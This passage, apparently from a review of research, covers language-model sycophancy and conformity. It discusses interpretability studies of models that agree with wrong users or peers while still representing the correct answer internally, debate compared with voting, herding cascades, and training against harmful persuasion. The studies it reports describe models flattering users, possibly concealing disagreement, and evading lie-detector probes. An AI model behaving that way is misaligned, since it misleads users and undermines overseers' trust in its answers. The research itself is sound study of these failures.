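For the first row, Bito and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models followed a simulated majority more readily when they were less certain of their own answers. The same pattern appeared in MUSE, but neither experiment compared the models' certainty with how often they were right.

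A model could match the calibrated column in any one row and still defer badly. A model that gives in to everybody whenever it is unsure passes the uncertainty test without considering who is speaking. One that ignores its peers will not double-count copies and will give the same answer in public and in private. A model that believes whatever it hears will also answer the same way in both settings. Even the distance from the Bayesian answer can mislead, as in the invented example where an unjustified push happened to bring the model closer to 75%. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) warns against mistaking sensitivity to such cues for correctness or trustworthy judgement.

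Varying both a peer's stated reliability and whether the peer will see the model's answer would rule out many of these explanations. A tester could tell a model that a peer is right 60% of the time in half of the prompts and 90% in the rest, and in half of each group add that the peer will see the model's answer. On a question with two options, the peer's answer should move the model's log-odds toward that answer by 0.4 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, with or without an audience. A model that moves by 1.5 every time is ignoring reliability. A model that moves by the right amounts in private but by 1.4 and 3.2 in public is weighing the evidence correctly and then adding a fixed amount for the audience. The exact standard in this design comes from Zhong and colleagues, and the change of audience comes from Bito and colleagues.

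The results would still depend on the procedure. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), hiding a model's earlier answer changed how often it gave in to its peers, from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B. Hiding the answer does not make the peers more reliable. When the model can see its earlier answer, it looks resistant to pressure but may only be repeating that answer.

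## Does a model that gives in still represent its own answer?

When a model switches to its peers' answer, its private answers help show whether it has changed its view or is misstating it. But whatever made the model agree in public may also shape its private answers. Some researchers have therefore examined the internal state of open-weight models at the moment they give in. The pressure comes from a user in some of these studies and from peers in others.

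### How researchers read a model's internal state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. Attention heads compute part of the update by bringing in information from earlier tokens, such as a name that a peer mentioned. Other components compute the rest, working on one token's list at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

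A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights so that, for example, the sum is high for false statements and low for true ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the residual stream contains that information in an easily extracted form. The weights define a direction, and states can lie at different positions along it.

Lenses translate the residual stream into words. The logit lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first adjusts for the average effect of the remaining layers, so it can detect words that the model is close to using but may not write.

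Probes and lenses show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, they disable some attention heads or remove a direction from the residual stream, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model once with pressure to agree and once without, then copy the state at one layer from one run into the other. If the state from the run without pressure restores the original answer, the pressure was acting through the state at that layer.

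### A signal that the user is wrong

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asks whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user has missed the mistake or detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey gave twelve open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, prompts in which a user answered a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?" Each prompt had one version with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. In a separate task, the models judged whether statements about other facts were true or false. Pandey then measured how much each attention head's output differed between the wrong and right versions.

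The attention heads that differed most were largely the same in both tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 appeared on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge, and that sycophantic models "register the error and agree anyway".

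The silencing result supports the narrower claim that the heads helped Gemma-2-2B resist the user on the 72% of questions where it did so before the heads were silenced. It doesn't show whether they also signalled an error on the 28% where the model already agreed. The steady accuracy is also a slight problem for Pandey's account, because a model that loses its error detector should get worse at detecting errors. Other parts of the model probably carry the same information.

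The original measurement has a similar gap, since it compares all the wrong-opinion prompts with all the right-opinion ones, whether or not the model gave in. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with only 3.5% of wrong opinions, so nearly all of its signal comes from questions where it didn't give in. In an appendix that separates the two outcomes, the internal leaning towards the correct reply in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B was stronger when the model went on to resist, and the difference was largest before the final layer. Pandey interprets this as a correct judgement that later layers override, but it could equally mean that the models registered the error less strongly when they gave in.

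Qwen3-8B is better evidence for Pandey's view. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, so the signal could not have come from cases where it resisted. A probe fitted to distinguish wrong opinions from right ones in its residual stream also worked on plain statements about other facts. Given one false and one true statement, the probe scored the false one higher 85% of the time. The model therefore agreed despite having the information that the opinions were wrong. However, the shared heads do not affect behaviour the same way in every model. Silencing them reduced agreement by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but had the opposite effect in Gemma-2-2B.

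Training against sycophancy changed the models' behaviour much more than their internal signal for telling true statements from false ones. Pandey used direct preference optimization on 1,000 pairs of responses, favouring those that corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. On a new set of questions, agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The probe's score for telling false statements from true ones was 84% before and after training in Mistral, and fell only from 67% to 65% in Gemma. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 reduced agreement in the 70B model from 39% to 3.5%, but the two tasks still shared 51 of the top 72 attention heads, compared with 57 before.

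Pandey says that training masks this circuit without removing it. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a model needs some signal that the user is wrong in order to correct them, so good training should preserve it. The newer Llama seems to depend on this signal more than the older version does. Removing the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones raised its agreement with wrong users by 27 points, compared with 10.5 in the older version.

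In the 70B models, replacing the shared heads' output with its average had no clear effect beyond that of averaging random heads' output. The shared heads have therefore not been shown to be necessary at that size, perhaps because other heads can perform the same function. Pandey uses "lying" only for a numerical signal that separates true assertions from false ones, and makes no claim about intent. The signal does not cover agreement with opinions on questions with no correct answer. In those cases, many of the same heads were active but wrote in an unrelated direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual and opinion sycophancy have a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

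### Where the correct answer goes

If a model registers the error and agrees anyway, one might expect to see the correct answer form inside it and then lose out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for this in multiple-choice questions. A user stated a wrong answer, and seven models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters chose it 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then applied the logit lens to two of the models. At each layer, they scored an option x by how strongly the lens favoured it:

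score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) ÷ (highest logit − lowest logit)

A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Here, the model's preferred option gets a 1 and its least preferred a 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, a preference for the correct answer emerged at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion included, the preference moved towards the user's answer instead, and the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Despite the paper's title, the user's opinion seems to have kept the model from reaching the correct answer rather than overriding it.

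Wang and colleagues copied Llama's internal state at layer 32, just before the output, from the neutral run into the pressured one. This reduced agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction made the model agree where it otherwise would not have. The swap shows that the state affects agreement, but it was made too late in the network to show much about where the change began. The results may also apply less to peers, because models were less sycophantic when the prompt attributed the opinion to a third person ("they believe") than when the user stated it directly.

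Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, did use peers. They selected 400 questions to which Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer with a probability above 80%. Three other models had written arguments for the same wrong answer, and when Llama saw them, it switched on 75.75% of the questions. Patching located the change at layers 14 to 18, close to where Wang and colleagues saw the preferences diverge. Copying the neutral state before layer 14 made no difference, while copying it at layer 18 or later restored almost all of the lost probability. Attention heads carried the effect. (The same heads may also carry good corrections, so blocking them is not an obvious cure.)

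Kumarappan and Mujoo then tried to undo the pressure by calculating the average difference between pressured and neutral states and subtracting a multiple of it. The probability of the peers' answer dropped by 32.5 points, but the correct answer gained only 10.5, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. If the model had still represented the correct answer intact, removing the pressure should have raised that answer's probability more. This is fairly good evidence that the representation had changed, although subtracting an average is a crude way to remove pressure and may damage other information.

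Base models, which have had only pre-training, gave in at least as often as their fine-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. So the main explanation can't be that models learn from human raters to politely hide their own answers. A base model could still learn polite agreement from human text, which contains plenty of it.

Their most striking result is weaker than it looks. They trained a probe on neutral runs to identify the correct option, and under pressure it was right only 18.75% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They take this as a sign that the peers' answer had replaced the correct one. But they read the probe at the final layer, immediately before the model writes a letter, where the residual stream has to contain that letter. If the model is about to give the peers' answer, the probe will pick up that answer whether or not the model still represents the correct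 one.

Before the main experiment of *Silent Dissent*, Ziang Ni and Peng Zou ran a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present and a working instrument should find it. A coordinator told the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer. The model's own letter should still have been detectable, but their readout, at a layer they had fixed in advance, ranked it first in 0 of 1,000 cases. So if a readout of the answer letter doesn't find the original answer, that is not evidence that the model was persuaded.

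### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou therefore looked for an intermediate step toward the answer. To complete a statement about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. They call Spain the bridge. In their experiment, the model first completes the statement alone. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model completes the statement again. With few exceptions, neither the model nor the peers write down the bridge, so a readout that finds it cannot simply be picking up a word from the conversation.

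The method works only for facts a model knows, which were 3% to 9% of the candidates. For each model, the researchers chose the layers and hypotheses using one set of facts and registered them before testing on another. They applied the J-lens at the point where the model begins its second answer, and recorded the share of readings in which the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens out of more than 128,000. They then subtracted the same share for a control, which was another country, city or university that nobody had mentioned. A score of 0.25 means the bridge's share was 25 percentage points higher than the control's.

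A second version replaced the model's first answer in the conversation with "(answer submitted)". The scores in the table cover only the cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
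| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the bridge when they gave in. They also did so when they had not answered before the peers answered. The model can therefore work out the bridge from the question and does not need to copy it from its earlier answer.

This also makes it less clear that the model is keeping its own view. A language model's only memory of an exchange is the text it is given. When that text leaves out its first answer, the model has no way to know that it ever disagreed with its peers. It works out the premise again and then gives an answer that doesn't follow from it.

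The signal exists but is often weak. When Ni and Zou counted only the top ten tokens, the score with the first answer visible was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other three models. Giving in also lowered the score, to between 6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 89% (Qwen3.5-4B) of its value on the same questions when the peers had agreed with the model. In the few cases where Qwen3.5-4B gave in at every round of a longer exchange, its score fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third.

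The models that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer more than models that had only seen that answer mentioned. Ni and Zou don't conclude from this that the models reconstructed the peers' reasoning. In most of their questions, the peers' answer fits many possible bridges, so the link may only be an association. Questions about capital cities are the exception, since Rome, for example, implies Italy, but three of the models never gave in on those questions.

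To test whether a model could still use its original bridge after giving in, the researchers pushed its internal state towards that bridge. At the most effective strength, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% when pushed towards an unrelated bridge. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, and Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B did not respond. This test was exploratory, and the researchers chose the strength after seeing the results. It suggests that the premise could still lead to the original answer in the Qwen models, but it does not show that the models were using the premise when they gave in.

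Another of their controls, run on the development facts, is evidence against reading the score as a measure of concealed disagreement. A coordinator again told each model what to state regardless of what it believed. The model had no reason to change its mind, so a signal of concealed disagreement should have been strong. It was weak in Qwen3.5-4B (0.25) and almost absent in the other three (0.04 or less), although all four had scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when answering alone. Ni and Zou conclude that a low score does not mean a model has abandoned its premise, since a model that has been told what to say need not work out the answer. This also affects how to interpret high scores, because the bridge appears when the model is working on the question, and this seems to matter more than whether the model disagrees with what it is about to state.

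### When the private view is known in advance

Another approach is to assign the private view instead of trying to detect it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) did this to study pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others support it. In each of 100 scenarios, such as a rule that everyone must return to the office, the prompts told 16 agents that they opposed the norm and 4 that they supported it. The agents confirmed their views in private and then discussed the norm. Across eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 64% and 94% of the opponents conformed in public. The prompts encouraged this by telling opponents to fit in and saying that others seemed to be in favour. With both lines removed, between 52% and 92% still conformed.

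A scoring program counted neutral remarks as conforming, so much of the measured conformity may be silence or hedging rather than false statements. An agent playing someone who dislikes office work is also not expressing the model's own view. YS recorded the agents' views only before the discussion, so some may have changed their minds during it. The title's "no one believes" is therefore an assumption of the set-up for everyone but the four supporters, and the experiment does not check whether it still holds at the end.

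It is also doubtful that "ignorance" of the others' views keeps these agents quiet. After the discussion, agents running on three of the models did underestimate the opposition, putting it at 42% to 66% on average instead of 80%. If this error had kept them quiet, correcting it should have led them to speak up. But when another participant announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed, public opposition rose by more than 30 points in at most 36% of the scenarios, and in none for Kimi-K2.7. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, a vaguer remark that several people shared the speaker's concerns worked better. These agents seem to respond more to the tone of the conversation than to how many others agree with them.

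The study shows that a gap between private and public positions can arise in groups of models, but it shows this for norms, not facts. In the discussions Huang and colleagues ran on factual questions, the gap was reversed, with more false answers in private than in public.

### Concealment, leftovers or a change of mind

Suppose a model says Rome while its internal state still represents Spain. One possibility is that the model conceals its disagreement: it still takes Madrid to be the answer but says Rome to agree with its peers, which would make its answer dishonest. Qwen3-8B's behaviour with users fits this reading, and so, to some extent, does how easily a push returned Qwen3.5-4B to its first answer. The coordinator experiment fits it poorly, because the trace was faintest in the case most likely to involve disagreement.

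The trace could also be a leftover computation. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, so the model automatically works out the country, while the peers' messages make Rome the most likely next word. The model would not be withholding a view, because it never connected the country with the peers' answer. This would explain why the bridge appears even when the model has given no earlier answer, and why it fades when a coordinator makes the question irrelevant.

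Alternatively, the model may really have changed its answer. A person whom three colleagues persuade that the answer is Rome can still remember the premise that first led them to Madrid, and remembering it would not make them a liar. The weakening of the bridge fits this explanation, and so does Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that removing the pressure did not recover the correct answer.

For agreement with peers, the leftover-computation explanation fits most of the results, with the Qwen models as the most likely exceptions. But each of the three explanations may be right for some models and some questions, and averages over hundreds of questions would hide this. Ni and Zou call their models "silent dissenters" but specify that the dissent is a represented premise, not a belief. MASK's working definition of a belief is a consistent answer to neutral questions. Under that definition, a trace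 is evidence of belief only if it predicts those answers.

Work on lie detectors gives further reasons for caution. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on the falsehoods the models produced. Many of the probes did not flag them reliably. A probe may therefore follow what a character believes, and a model that has just read three peers answer "Rome" could be continuing the conversation as a speaker who accepts that answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models that had learned to hold hidden beliefs, as their written reasoning confirmed. Probes that detected lies told on instruction did much worse on these models. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

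Suppose a model has agreed with its peers that Rome is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. A tester could narrow down the explanations by leaving the peers' messages in place and asking two questions in separate copies of the conversation: which country the Sagrada Familia is in, and what capital the model would name if no peer could see its answer. If the model answers Spain and Madrid, it was probably concealing its disagreement. If it answers Spain and Rome, its answers are inconsistent because it isn't using the correct country to work out the capital. If it answers Italy and Rome, the peers have changed its answer about the country as well.

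## Does agreement reached by discussion track the truth?

Researchers who study conformity usually script the peers' answers. In a real discussion, the models write their own answers, and each revision changes what the others read next. Most of the groups below are copies of one open-weight model with 7 to 10 billion parameters, and no user pressures them.

The usual format is multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. An agent here is one running copy of a model, and nobody assigns it a side to defend. A debate goes like this:

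1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, along with its own previous response.
3. Each agent writes a revised answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree.
5. If they still disagree, the most common answer wins.

A debate therefore usually includes a vote, and voting can raise accuracy without any discussion. Finding out what the discussion adds requires comparing the accuracy of the final answer with that of a vote on the answers the models gave before the discussion.

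### Debate or vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with teams of five agents. They used seven sets of questions, which covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two sets) and which of two responses people prefer. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
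| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate beat a single agent, but a vote without discussion did better still. Much of the vote's lead comes from the two maths tasks. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. Discussion made little difference on the other five tasks, where debate scored 1.3 points higher than the vote for Qwen and 1.4 points lower for Llama.

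To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues describe an agent as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. If pₜ is the probability that an agent gives the correct answer in round t, then on average it doesn't change:

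E[pₜ | earlier rounds] = pₜ₋₁

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. It can rise or fall in any one debate, but it has no tendency to do either.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the correct one and 4 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. When they exchange answers, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which brings the weights to 9 and 6 and leaves the probability of a correct answer at 60%. If all five are right, it rises to 73%, and if only one is, it falls to 47%. A vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one exchange is right 67.5% of the time, because a lucky or unlucky first round affects all five agents.

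The theorem assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs and all see each other's answers. It also assumes that they count answers and ignore reasons, so they are no more likely to adopt a correct answer than a wrong one with the same number of votes. The agents don't make full use of the votes, since each would be right 68% of the time instead of 60% if it adopted the majority's answer. Even then, the group would do no better than if it had voted at the start, because equally reliable agents that exchange only answers have no other information to pool.

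Reasons can supply that information. Suppose correct answers come with reasons that hold up when checked, so each correct answer counts double. After one exchange, an agent in the example is right about 66% of the time, and the vote is right about 77% of the time. Choi and colleagues imitated a perfect checker by using the answer key to lock in any correct answer an agent gave. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, six points above the vote. This is an upper limit, since the key also locks in lucky guesses. When they used the majority's answer instead of the key, accuracy was only about 76%, no better than voting.

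Agents can become less accurate during discussion even when they could check each other's reasons. Between the first and fifth exchanges, the average Qwen agent's accuracy fell from 54% to 49% on arithmetic, from 77% to 73% on school maths and from 49% to 40% on logic. These are the tasks where a peer's steps are easiest to check. Accuracy stayed almost level on the other four tasks, as the theorem predicts. The full drop on arithmetic is probably larger, because a single agent working alone scored 81%, compared with 54% after the first exchange. It isn't clear whether persuasion caused that drop or something more mundane, such as unfinished answers.

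Scoring errors may also have made debate look better than voting in earlier work. With an older program for extracting answers from the text, debate scored 75.3% on school maths and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues had agents write their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

### Discussion or a second look alone

Agents in a debate might improve in later rounds only because they get another chance to think. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, therefore compared debate with isolated self-correction. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds. In every condition, the team's answer was the one most agents gave. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same request to revise but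 saw only its own previous answer. A third group saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone had an effect.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large and unusual numbers into school maths problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Questions | Model | One agent, one try | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
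|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate was never the best method, although its shortfall was not statistically significant for Llama. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because each agent had to read the responses of nine others. The first row is based on 1,017 questions and each of the other rows on 100. The other columns also benefit from a vote among ten agents, so comparing them with the first column does not isolate the effect of revision.

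Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish three ways debate fails. The first is sycophantic conformity, in which agents adopt the most common answer from the previous round. Qwen agents did so 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. This rate counts both right and wrong answers, so sensible agents could also score highly. The comparison with self-correction is stronger evidence, because debate led to more agents agreeing (90.1% versus 81.7%) but accuracy was six points lower.

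In the second, contextual fragility, the added text disrupts an agent's reasoning without making it agree with anyone. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers and fixed only 10.7% of their wrong ones, and agreement within the team fell. The limit on reply length may partly explain this. If the reported 3,384 output tokens per problem cover the ten replies of the last round, as the length of the prompts suggests, the replies averaged 338 tokens under a limit of 350. Many would then have been cut off before the agent stated its answer. The researchers had raised the limit for MMLU-Hard because the lower limit had led to badly formatted replies, especially from Ministral.

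The third failure is consensus collapse, where at least one agent has the correct answer but the vote selects a different one. This happened on 32.3% of GSM-Hard problems for Ministral and 24.3% of MMLU-Hard questions for Llama. The MMLU-Hard figure overstates how much knowledge the team discarded, because ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the correct answer 94% of the time.

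### What moves an agent, and what it does to the group

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, trace changes of answer to parts of a peer's message and to its stated source, though they don't rank individual agents by influence. They ran debates between three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, and compared them with agents that reflected alone for as many rounds. If an agent's earlier answer was X and a peer's was Y, they measured the peer's pull as

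log P(Y) − log P(X)

and recorded how it changed when they edited the message. For Qwen, the peer's bare answer raised this by 0.59, while its reasoning without the final answer raised it by 1.31. In terms of odds, the answer alone made Y 1.8 times as likely relative to X, and the reasoning 3.7 times. The counting model leaves out this influence. But reasoning can be influential without being right, so a large effect does not show that agents check it.

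The same text influenced an agent more when the prompt labelled it as the agent's own earlier response, by 0.75 to 1.30 depending on the model. Copies of one model had written all the responses, so the label didn't indicate quality. The agents responded more sensibly to descriptions of a peer. Changing the peer's described track record from poor to strong affected them more than changing its status from ordinary person to professor (0.56 against 0.08 for Qwen). A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

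To see when an answer changes, the researchers interrupted agents that had just read their peers' responses and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer while reflecting alone. Some gap is expected because, in a debate, a peer has often already stated the new answer. Still, much of the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers' responses seems to justify an answer it has already chosen.

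The group's answer after debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers. On questions where every agent had given a readable answer, the gain was 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and an uncertain 0.5 for Llama. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection. When agents began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. In those cases, debate left the group's answer unchanged but removed the sign that anyone had disagreed.

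Batra and colleagues used the formula that converts correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. They estimated that, on questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. On such questions, agreement after a long debate is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

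### When one agent decides

In some systems, a single agent consults the others and then gives the final answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent responses from five peers. Some peers tried to answer correctly, and the rest were told to argue for the same wrong answer, inventing evidence if necessary. The questions tested academic knowledge, social bias and the choice of software tools.

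When all five peers were honest, the deciding agent's accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Most deciding agents withstood one or two peers arguing for the wrong answer, but accuracy collapsed once three did. The reasoning model o4-mini also lost accuracy sharply at that point. When all five peers argued for the wrong answer, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

This happened partly because the agent was following instructions. The prompt asked it to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", and it had not first given an answer of its own. A majority of wrong peers will mislead any agent that follows such an instruction faithfully. The experiment therefore shows how a system with this design fails, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would abandon its own judgement.

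The other results are harder to attribute to the instruction. Nobody told the deciding agent which model had written a response, yet Qwen2.5 14B opponents misled a Qwen2.5 7B agent more than 7B opponents did. On several tasks, the 14B model also misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments from the same model family are more persuasive. Although trusting a better argument is usually reasonable, it misled the agent here because the more capable opponent was better at defending a falsehood.

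A single opponent also lowered accuracy more with a longer argument. On the social bias questions, the 7B agent's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points when the argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. The 14B agent lost about 10 points on questions where the text supplied the answer, and almost none where the correct reply was that the answer couldn't be known. A longer argument can also contain more invented evidence, so length alone may not explain the loss.

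### Cascades

When agents act one after another, later ones may never form an independent view, whereas in a debate every agent starts with its own answer. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied this by adapting a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent acted.

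They ran 17 separate populations for each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One population never saw the counts. Eight saw them beside titles in random order, and eight saw the titles sorted by popularity. If q(i) is song i's share of recommendations without counts and p(i) its share with them, the drift from independent judgement is

D = Σ p(i) log[p(i) ÷ q(i)]

All counts start at zero, so a few early recommendations can put a song ahead. More agents then choose to read its lyrics, and because agents can recommend only songs they have read, its lead grows. The counts made every model's choices drift, and populations of the same model ended up with different hits. When titles were sorted, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal without counts did, for all 13 models.

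In 15 of 16 groups in the human experiment, later choices moved back towards the songs people liked independently. The models' choices showed no consistent movement back. The comparison is approximate because, among other differences, people listened to the music while the models read lyrics. Choosing between songs also has no correct answer, so this is evidence of lost independence but not of lost truthfulness.

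Some of Hashemi and colleagues' comparisons show what weakens a cascade, though they did not try to stop one that had already started. The drift was smaller for 12 of the 13 models when titles appeared in random order, and it shrank when agents could assess twelve songs instead of four. Reasoning models drifted less than others, as did models that scored higher on a general capability index. Making the agents' choices less random did not help. Withholding the counts removes the feedback, so a system could collect independent judgements first and reveal the counts later.

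Populations of language models can also settle on opinions that their members would reject alone. In simulations with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, each agent's choice depended on its own leaning and a pull towards the majority. When that pull is strong enough, a majority for the disfavoured opinion can sustain itself, because each agent sees the others holding it. A few agents that keep pushing one opinion can shift the population to it, and the population may still hold it after they stop. The simulations tested opinions rather than factual answers, but the result means that testing each model alone can't establish how a population of them will behave.

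### When discussion helps

Discussion is most likely to improve on a vote when agents know different things. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. Different models should bring more varied knowledge, since a role does not teach a model anything new. *ReConcile* (2024), by Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal, reports better reasoning from round-table discussions among diverse models. But Bertalanič and Fortuna cite work by Wynn and colleagues in which debate among mixed models reduced accuracy, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

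It also helps if a correct minority can prove its case. A vote discards one correct answer among four identical wrong ones, but a discussion can recover it if the other agents can run a program, redo a calculation or look up a quotation. The locked-in answers in Choi and colleagues' experiment give a rough estimate of the possible gain. The minority also has to speak up, and a model may not do so even while it still represents the premise for a different answer. None of these experiments trained agents to recognise good corrections, although researchers have begun to train teams to balance persuasion with resistance to it.

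Finally, the agents need to answer independently before they talk, and the system should keep those answers. If three agents end up agreeing on A, their first answers show whether each reached A alone or one switched from B. If the original vote was 2–1 and no agent then gave a reason the others could check, the agreement is no stronger evidence for A than that vote was.

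## Can training teach a model to accept good corrections and refuse bad ones?

Prompts that ask a model to be careful mostly make it change fewer answers, including wrong ones it should change. Training could do better if it taught the model when a disagreement should change its answer. Four research groups have tested this on questions with known answers. Two trained models to respond to other models or simulated peers, and two trained them to respond to a simulated user. All the trained models are open-weight, and all but one have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

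A simple way to compare the results is to subtract the harmful revision rate from the beneficial one. The difference measures how selective a model is. If a model changes its answer at the same rate whether the other party is right or wrong, the difference is zero, however high or low that rate is.

### Two ways a conversation could go

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced persuasion-balanced training. Its training data come from conversations between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

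1. Both models answer a trivia question separately.
2. They take turns to reply. At each turn, the model writes several alternative replies under different instructions. When its role is to persuade, it argues from logic, from emotion or from its own credibility. When its role is to listen, one instruction tells it to treat the other agent as an expert, and another tells it never to change its answer.
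3. Each reply starts a new branch of the conversation. A branch ends when the two models agree, or after four turns.
4. A program scores every reply against the answer key, starting from the ends of the branches.

The score of a reply is

score = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that directly follow it

When a model has the correct answer and its partner argues for a wrong one, a reply that gives in scores 0 and ends the branch. A reply that keeps the correct answer scores 1 point, plus 2 more if two of the partner's next replies adopt that answer. The two replies then form a training pair, in which the reply that keeps the correct answer is preferred. When the partner has the correct answer, the preferred reply should be the one that accepts it.

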